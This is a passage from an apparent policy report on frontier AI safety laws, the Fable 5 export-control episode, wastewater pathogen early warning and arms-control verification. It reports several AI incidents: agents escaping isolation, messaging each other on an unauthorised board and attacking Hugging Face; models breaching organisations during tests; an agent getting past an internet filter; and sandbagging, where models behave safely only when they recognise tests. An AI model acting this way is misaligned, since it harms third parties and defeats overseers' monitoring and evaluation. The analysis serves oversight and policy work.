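The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26. Most of their duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that trained such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

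| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **What they publish** | A summary of training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California |
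| **What they test** | The model's dangers, including by attacking its safeguards | Whatever their own framework promises | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Outside audit** | None each year, but the Commission can test a model itself | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | Two days for the worst infrastructure failures and five for serious cyber breaches, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
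| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| **Start** | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026, older models in August 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

The European duties are the most extensive. The news site Arab 48 explains that developers of systemic-risk models must look for weaknesses and possible misuse, reduce the risks they find, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

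A code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), signatories commit to having a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The framework should define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when the company's models might get there. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance in some other way.

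The three state laws are so similar because legislators borrowed from one another. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the next year, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with California's text almost word for word. Legislators restored some stronger terms in negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislature's bill had set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any after that, and the final version cut both to a tenth of those amounts (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

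All three states set the threshold for a catastrophic risk far below a global catastrophe. They define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

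The definition of an incident that developers must report is narrower. Under SB 53, stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in the summer. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The attack was alarming, but it might not have met these conditions. A law meant to give early notice of danger should cover near misses more clearly.

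### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the developer's own use of its models. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

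If a company's framework promises to test before release whether each new model could help with biological weapons, the company now risks a fine as well as bad publicity for skipping the test. But the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce if the framework says only that the company "may consider" testing. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like this in most of the frameworks they scored.

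Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and it did not prohibit the change. Making commitments enforceable may lead companies to write vaguer ones, because the attorney general can sue over specific commitments.

The law still improves on purely voluntary frameworks by making companies address subjects they would rather avoid. They must now address how they protect model weights, the area where the White House signatories had disclosed least, although they can redact details that would help a thief. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

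The attorney general first has to learn that a company has broken its framework. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

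The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If it broke its framework to release a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would gain about $3.8 million. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to produce documents, which may worry it more than the fine.

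Smaller developers face even less pressure. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, whatever its revenue. But the clauses on fines in SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE Act refer only to large developers. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model without risking these fines.

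### Who checks the developers?

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

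These rules make it harder for a developer to buy a favourable opinion, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The state receives only the redacted copy. The audit measures a developer mainly against its own framework, so one that promises little could pass easily.

The late start is meant to give people time to build the necessary expertise, about a year and a half according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes a year earlier, but only the Illinois requirement has the force of law.

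California has since added two laws on outside auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Unlike Illinois law, neither draft would have required developers to have their models checked.

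### What a licence would change

These laws do not let any state official block the release of a model. The original RAISE bill came closer. According to MultiState, it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made that judgement. The final text has no such ban.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact details, not the safety of the model, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

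The European Commission has more power. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it can act only once it has found a problem, and developers don't need its approval to launch.

Licensing would reverse the burden of proof. At present a regulator has to show that a company broke a rule, usually after the event. Under a licence, the company would have to show that its model was safe enough before proceeding, and the regulator could attach conditions or later revoke the licence. The US Food and Drug Administration already treats medical devices this way. Rost reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, and that it can order recalls and withdraw authorisation.

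Most of those devices do one narrow task, such as reading a scan, with an algorithm that doesn't change after approval. None used generative AI. Reviewers can check such a device's answers against the correct ones, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Developers also haven't agreed on the point at which a capability becomes too dangerous to release. Without that threshold, a licensing agency would have to choose between approving nearly everything and refusing models on grounds it could not defend in court.

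China has something closer to a licence for AI. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues write that providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", and that Chinese rules mainly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes. A government can therefore have the power to block a model without testing it for the catastrophic risks most relevant to this report.

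The timing of a licence also matters. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, so a licence to release the model would have come too late to stop them. To cover attacks before release, the law would have to require developers to get permission before a large training run or extensive internal use, which would be much more intrusive than licensing releases.

### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline?

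On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls, not an AI safety law, to restrict both models. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, would require any foreign person to have an export licence to use either model, even inside the United States (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)).

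Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it complied with the government's restriction by shutting both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they could get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that several rival models could find the same software flaws. The company kept the underlying model and added a filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*, 2026).

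Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A licensing agency would use those words, but Anthropic had no published safety standard to meet. And if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model while the company's own foreign employees lost access.

In March the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal judge later paused. That dispute may be unrelated to the one over export controls, but published criteria and a right of appeal would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one. OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a similar request, said such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

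### Europe's first requests

The best-documented enforcement of an AI safety law is in Europe. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

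One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the figure of 30 refers to the requests about training data and copyright, though some news reports connect it with safety.

A request does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model, and the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

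In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays this report without verifying it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed what the requests were about but did not name the companies.

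The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the official is right, the Commission can act after an escape but may struggle to demand better containment beforehand. The state laws are clearer because they explicitly cover risks from internal use.

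Much less is public about enforcement in the United States. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 is in force during 2026. California keeps incident reports and internal risk assessments confidential, and its first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law can pre-empt, or replace, state law on the same subject. Opponents of state regulation argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

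An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues conclude that pre-empting the state AI laws would generally take an act of Congress. The administration opposes state regulation as a burden on the industry, yet it has suspended a leading American model without notice.

The argument that state laws create 50 sets of rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, because they share definitions and thresholds. Each state can also let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least roughly equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires outside audits.

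The three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in early December would go further than any state law by letting the federal government block dangerous models. Their effect on the states would depend on whether Congress set a minimum that states could exceed, as Amodei wants, or a single standard that overrode stricter state rules. A single standard could improve safety if it let the government block releases. If it required only disclosure, it could remove Illinois's audits and put little in their place.

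### Changed behaviour or lower risk?

The Fable 5 order is the clearest case of a government changing a developer's behaviour. Anthropic withdrew the model at once and returned it 18 days later with a new filter. It is much less certain that this made the public safer. If rival models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, a criminal could have used one of them while Fable 5 was unavailable.

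In Europe, the duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025, before enforcement began. A year later, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. Some may not have been late, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale into line. Still, many companies appear to wait until somebody can fine them. This evidence is about copyright and transparency, and companies may take dangerous capabilities more seriously.

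The safety frameworks are weak evidence that the state laws have had an effect, because the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. The law may still stop a company from quietly abandoning its framework.

No evidence yet shows that any of these laws has lowered the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations in 2026, while SB 53 and the European duties were in force. These incidents show that publishing a framework is not enough to keep a model contained. They don't prove that the laws are useless, since there might have been more incidents without them, and the Commission could not impose fines until August.

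Better evidence would come from comparing developers above and below the legal thresholds, or the same developers before and after a law took effect. Researchers would need to know how often each company's safeguards failed. King and Lenox had such figures for chemical plants, but the states' annual incident reports will be anonymous and combine all companies.

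## Could early warning stop a catastrophe in time?

AI safety laws require developers to report serious incidents so that officials can act before something worse happens. Health agencies hope to detect epidemics early by testing sewage and travellers. Both are forms of early warning, which means detecting an outbreak, a dangerous capability or an incident soon enough to limit the harm. Early warning can still work after a laboratory has had an accident or a DNA supplier has skipped its checks. But there may be very little time to respond, because infections that double every three days grow a thousandfold in a month.

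### From a sewage sample to a decision

Doctors usually discover an outbreak when sick people come to them. Detecting one before then requires sampling many people at once, usually through sewage. One sample from a treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody has to agree to a test. But the viral material in sewage is very dilute. McLaren (2026) reports in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that human viruses account for only about 1 in 10,000 of the RNA sequences in one large set of American wastewater data. Most of the rest comes from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes.

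A nasal swab contains far more of a respiratory virus but covers only one person. *Threat Net* (Sharma, Pannu and colleagues, 2023) proposed sampling patients in hospital emergency departments, where infections are common but patients are already ill.

Most laboratories then use a PCR test, which detects only the pathogens it was designed for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in the sample, so it can also reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Software has to pick the few suspicious sequences out of billions.

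Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* describes two ways to flag such threats from genetic sequences. Software can check a sequence for signs of genetic engineering or a resemblance to a known pathogen. This works with a single sample, but someone could design a pathogen to avoid those signs. Software can also track how often each sequence appears from week to week and flag those that spread like an epidemic. Growth is much harder to disguise, but tracking it takes many samples and may produce more false alarms.

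An expert then has to identify the flagged sequence. In November 2025, SecureBio and its partners found mumps virus in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus was identical to a vaccine strain used abroad and matched neither the strains in circulation nor the American vaccine. It probably came from a traveller vaccinated shortly before flying. SecureBio now uses AI models for clear-cut flags, which has cut its reviewers' work by about 80%.

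Confirmation matters because real attacks are so rare. CASPER, the wastewater network to which SecureBio belongs, had 27 sites in nine American states by the end of 2025. If it tested each site weekly and one test in 1,000 gave a false alarm, it would have about 1.4 false alarms a year. Specialists put the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, which would mean more than 400 false alarms for every real one. Officials would be right to want a second sample before closing an airport, but getting one takes time.

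### What does it cost to find a rare virus?

The best published estimates come from Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. They compared 481 wastewater samples from four studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses at the time. From this they calculated what fraction of the genetic material in a sample comes from each virus at a given level of infection.

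They count a virus as detected once 100 of its fragments have appeared. Suppose it makes up a fraction *r* of all sequences in a week when 1% of people catch it. To detect it before *c* per cent of people have had it, a laboratory must read roughly this many sequences a week:

*n* = 100 / (*r* × *c*)

For the virus that causes COVID-19, *r* ranged from 2.4 × 10^−7 in the most sensitive study to 3.8 × 10^−10 in the least. Detecting it at 1% would therefore take about 400 million to 260 billion sequences a week. The table shows the cost for one site.

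| Virus and method | Yearly cost to detect it by 1% infected | By 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, reading everything | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to more than $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with probes for known respiratory viruses | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

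The highest figures in the first two rows come from one study whose samples contained very little of either virus. Grimm and colleagues suspect that local sewers and laboratory methods explain much of the variation, so a city can't know its own costs until it has tried. The probes in the last row pull out genetic material from about 40 known viruses before sequencing. They make detecting those viruses much cheaper but may make it harder to find unfamiliar ones, and finding unfamiliar viruses is the main reason to use metagenomic sequencing.

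*Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023) found that sequencing all the genetic material in sewage was not sensitive enough to track how viruses were changing. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that by April 2025 a billion pairs of sequences cost less than $1,000, an eighth of the price two years earlier. The NAO, or Nucleic Acid Observatory, is now SecureBio's detection team.

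Testing waste from aircraft toilets could reduce costs further. McLaren and colleagues at the CDC and the company Ginkgo Biosecurity found that human viruses were typically 13 times as abundant in pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport as in the city's sewage. If one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, the sequencing needed to detect the virus would cost about $75 with aircraft waste, instead of $1,000 with sewage. But the comparison used only four days of samples from one airport. Far fewer people contribute to an aircraft sample, so it can miss a rare infection.

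Actual detections are harder to judge. CASPER once found measles in sewage from more than a million people when only one of them was known to have it, and it had detected measles 21 more times by March 2026. SecureBio says nobody has yet checked how many measles cases the network missed.

### How much time does a better detector gain?

Take a city of 10 million people with one first case and infections that double every three days. The number of days until a share *s* of the city has caught the disease is

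*t* = 3 log₂(*s* × 10,000,000)

A system that detects infections at 1%, or 100,000 cases, will do so after about 50 days. The table uses published thresholds, where they exist, instead of the assumed 1%.

| System | Share infected at the alarm | People infected | Days after the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sequencing of city sewage, for a flu-like virus (Kaufman) | 2% | 200,000 | 53 |
| Assumed | 1% | 100,000 | 50 |
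| Assumed | 0.1% | 10,000 | 40 |
| Aircraft waste at six airports (IFP) | 0.04% | 4,000 | 36 |
| Nasal swabs at 20 airports (IFP) | 0.015% | 1,500 | 32 |

The last two rows come from IFP's simulations of a proposed national system that would cost up to $100 million a year, including $44 million for the swabs and $10 million for the aircraft waste. The percentages refer to air travellers, so they are only a rough guide for a whole city. Testing travellers would probably detect a foreign outbreak sooner than testing city sewage would, but a local outbreak later.

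The swab system is more than 100 times as sensitive as the sewage system, but it raises the alarm only three weeks earlier. Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity gains about ten days. Greater sensitivity had the same limited value in Freitas's calculation for airborne replicators.

Delays matter for the same reason. If a result takes an extra seven days, the number of infections multiplies by 2^(7/3), or about five. Kaufman's 2% assumes nine days from sample to result. SecureBio reported in the summer of 2026 that results still took 14 days, which would raise the figure to about 6%. It hopes to reach three days within a year, which would lower the figure to 0.5%. Cutting the delay from 14 days to three would help as much as making the detector nearly 13 times as sensitive. SecureBio expects to save most of those 11 days through better transport, automation and data processing, without new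 research.

The OpenAI Foundation is funding this work with a $17.2 million grant. SecureBio, which also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, says that a separate team does the testing and that the grant places no limits on what SecureBio can publish.

### Two American systems

The CDC began asking arriving travellers for voluntary nasal swabs in 2021. By August 2024 the programme had tested more than 600,000 travellers and 1,200 wastewater samples across 10 airports. Its best-known success was an early one. It was the first to detect two new forms of the Omicron variant in the United States, finding BA.2, which soon became dominant, seven days before anyone else and BA.3, which never spread widely, 43 days before. Testing travellers can therefore give useful warning, but in this case the laboratories already knew which virus to look for.

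The programme is also small. CBS News reports that it tests aircraft wastewater at only four of the 333 airports that receive international passengers. A larger version would probably help. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* simulated outbreaks reaching England and Wales and found that sampling aircraft waste there could detect them earlier.

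BioWatch, a much older system, has a worse record. The Department of Homeland Security started it in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks in more than 30 American cities. Collectors draw air through filters, and workers test the filters in a laboratory for a short list of pathogens. Asimov Press' *Keeping Ahead of Contagion* notes that this kind of monitoring could take up to 36 hours, too slow to keep people from breathing in the agent. A warning could still help, because antibiotics can save people exposed to anthrax if they start taking them soon enough.

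In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had no reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect an attack. The department had never defined how well the system needed to perform. Between 2003 and 2014 BioWatch reported 149 positive results, and none came from an attack. Many were real detections of harmless bacteria closely related to the ones it was designed to detect. In 2014 the department cancelled a faster, automated replacement over doubts about its cost and effectiveness.

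The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2021 that BioWatch had equipment in only 22 states and looked for only six of the 14 biological agents known to be threats. BioWatch was a government programme with a budget and a legal basis, so its failures suggest that public control alone does not make a warning system work. SecureBio plans to hire outsiders to look for gaps in its system that an attacker might exploit, the kind of test BioWatch needed before it expanded to dozens of cities.

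### After the alarm

Detection slows an epidemic only if somebody acts on it. Suppose that on the day of the alarm the example city takes measures that make new infections halve every week. The final total will then be about 3.3 times the number of infections at the alarm. Acting when 0.1% of the city has been infected leads to about 33,000 infections, and acting at 1% leads to about 330,000. If officials receive the 1% warning but argue for a week before acting, the total rises to about 1.7 million, the same as if the laboratory had raised the alarm a week later.

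In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus within weeks of the first reported cases, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Many governments in Europe and America did not take strong measures until March, a delay that better sewage tests would not have prevented.

Bradshaw doubts that anyone would detect a well-hidden pathogen early enough to stamp it out, but argues that an alarm would still be valuable after one person in 1,000 or even one in 100 has caught it. That is true if people can act on the alarm. They can stay at home or wear better masks, and companies can start work on a vaccine.

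The strongest argument for sewage sequencing is that it could detect slow, silent infections. Kaufman's example is a faster-spreading version of HIV, which could infect most of the population before anyone knew it existed. If infections doubled every 60 days, they would take almost three years to reach 1% of the example city, and a week's delay in detection would mean only about 8% more infections. Detecting the virus at 0.1% instead of 1% would give about 200 days' more warning, so sensitivity would matter much more than speed. Doctors would be little help in spotting it early, because untreated HIV typically takes about a decade to cause AIDS.

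*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, simulated an outbreak in a deployed military population. Environmental sampling detected it fastest, followed by wearable sensors and then symptom monitoring. But the first two lost much of their advantage when the disease was highly contagious, developed quickly or made most people ill, because doctors would notice such an outbreak fairly soon anyway. An expensive warning system therefore helps least in a fast, obvious epidemic, which also leaves the least time to respond.

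### What gives warning in AI?

Capability tests can give the earliest warning about an AI model because a developer can run them before anyone outside has access. Their results have already changed what companies do, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But tests miss any capability that the testers fail to elicit.

Early warning is harder when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which advanced models deliberately did worse on evaluations, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The problem arises whenever a model behaves differently on tasks that look artificial, even if it has no human-like motives.

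Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 1% of realistic tasks. In 300 tests, its developer would have a 95% chance of seeing that action at least once. If the model can tell that it is being tested in four out of five tests, and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 45%. The developer could compensate by running more tests, unless the model recognises all of them. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but a realistic test of hacking skill may need systems that resemble real ones, and mistakes in setting up such tests have already caused harm.

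Developers therefore also need to monitor what their models do during training, testing and everyday use. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well this monitoring works.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
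| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, with full reports on 26 August | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter in training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The dates come from the companies' own reports and press coverage of them. SecureBio points out that Meta also disclosed, within about a month of OpenAI and Anthropic, that a model had compromised another company's systems during a test. Anthropic announced a fourth incident of its own in September.

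The Hugging Face attack is the most worrying test of monitoring. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A monitor had plenty of evidence to find, yet Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week.

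Anthropic's first breach happened at least three months before the public heard about it. It was probably less damaging than the Hugging Face attack, but other developers were running similar tests during those months and could have used the information. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the break-ins were discovered, which may have prevented further incidents.

### A warning system borrowed from banking

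In July 2026 Mehta proposed a warning system for AI based on the rules governments adopted for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, regulators checked banks one by one and overlooked risks building up across all of them. Mehta thinks AI oversight has a similar gap, particularly for models that developers use internally.

The proposal has two layers. In the first, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge how serious each report was and pass it to specialists who had already agreed how to respond. They might, for example, disconnect a system from the network or take the most severe cases to the National Security Council.

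The second layer would set safeguards according to three scores. The first multiplies the computing power used to train a model by ratings of its autonomy and reach, each from 0 to 1. The second counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of questioning it from outside. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A risky or poorly tested model would need more audits, tighter isolation or a slower rollout, much as a bank with risky loans needs more capital. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capabilities were advancing unusually fast.

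The strongest argument for a coordinator is that it could see patterns no single company can. Similar test breaches happened at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2026. If the first company to discover one had reported it promptly, the others could have checked their own test environments.

The scores are less convincing. A very capable model with no connection to the outside world would score close to zero for reach and therefore for overall risk. But isolation can fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents. Mehta suggests a minimum reach score for very capable models, which helps only if the minimum is high enough to allow for such failures. A model that recognises tests could also earn an excellent score for safe behaviour by behaving safely only during them.

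Companies would have a strong incentive to manipulate the numbers, as banks did with their own estimates of risk. International banking rules now prevent a bank's internal models from reducing its measured risk below 72.5% of the standard figure. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit such manipulation in AI. But auditors can check a bank's accounts against its assets and debts, and they have nothing equivalent to check measures of AI capability against. Central banks can also lend to a failing bank, but nobody has a comparable way to protect the public from a model that is already spreading.

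Mehta admits that the scores could give false assurance, and lists seven ways the system might fail. One is that the government might use the reports to spy on developers or punish companies it dislikes. That concern is reasonable after the unexplained standards behind the Fable 5 order, and Mehta suggests limiting how officials can use the data and making the system expire unless legislators renew it. Nobody has tried the system yet. Mehta would begin a pilot by asking the organisations involved whether the plan is feasible, and would test it mainly through simulated emergencies that measure how quickly reports lead to action. The reporting layer seems worth building even if the scores prove useless.

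### Does warning work without a duty to report?

The proposal would start as a voluntary pilot and might later become law. Mehta has two US agencies in mind as coordinators, but neither can currently force a company to report an AI incident. The paper assumes that the main developers will comply.

A health agency can detect outbreaks by sampling sewage, without cooperation from the people who cause them, but it needs continued government funding. The UK Health Security Agency has received £3 million to expand PRISM, a programme that tests wastewater for many pathogens, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026). In the United States, much of the work on metagenomic sequencing of sewage has relied on donors, who can lose interest.

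The European Union is making wastewater monitoring compulsory. Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige* reports that Sweden must put the duty into law by 31 July 2027, and that the public health agency would decide where and how often towns take samples. Monitoring already covers 43% of Swedes, and the state expects to pay less than half a krona per person a year. The cost is low partly because the weekly tests look for selected viruses, mainly those that cause COVID-19 and influenza. The agency has also stored samples since 2023, so it can trace where a new pathogen had been once somebody has identified it. That could help with a slow infection but would come too late for a fast one.

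An outbreak alarm comes after the first infections, so it can only limit the harm, though in the best case it does so greatly. In 2003 health workers stopped SARS after about 8,000 known cases by isolating patients, who were most contagious when they were visibly ill. Isolation would work much less well against a disease that people spread before they have symptoms.

Testing an AI model can prevent harm altogether if it reveals the danger while the developer still controls the model and is willing to withhold it. That chance disappears once the weights are published or stolen. An incident report usually comes too late to help the first victim, but it may protect others.

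AI developers hold most of the evidence for either kind of warning on their own computers. They disclosed several embarrassing incidents in 2026 without waiting for a court order. But Hugging Face had made the worst one public before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many incidents remain secret. Companies failed to report an estimated 90% of materials to the American nanomaterials programme, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough.

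A legal duty to report incidents would make hiding them riskier, provided that it covered near misses, which the current state laws mostly do not. It would not help with incidents the developer failed to notice, so lawmakers would have to require monitoring as well as reporting. Otherwise, a developer could comply by not looking for incidents.

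## Can international rules on dual-use technology be verified?

A government can make its own developers and laboratories report incidents, but it has no authority over those in other countries. Treaties are meant to fill this gap. They work better with verification, which means that members can check on one another through inspections, data or technical means. The three main treaty systems for weapons of mass destruction differ widely in how much verification they allow.

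| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What states declare** | All nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts | Nothing by law, though members have promised yearly reports |
| **Who inspects** | International Atomic Energy Agency | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Nobody |
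| **What inspectors can measure** | Weights of uranium and plutonium, and stray particles | Quantities of listed chemicals, and their residues | There is no agreed measure |
| **What can follow a breach** | A report to the UN Security Council | Loss of voting rights, or a report to the Security Council | A complaint to the Security Council |

### Counting plutonium and inspecting factories

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They also check the accounts:

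*unaccounted for* = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Accounts of nuclear material rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant separates eight tonnes a year from spent fuel, a standard measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, the yearly accounts alone would give them a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if it exceeded about 3.3 times that error, or 264 kilograms. That is enough for about 33 bombs, so inspectors also balance the accounts more often and rely on seals and cameras. Few countries have plants this large, and at an ordinary reactor inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

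Undeclared material has been a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol, under which countries declare more of their activities and inspectors can visit more places. Countries can choose whether to accept it, and most have.

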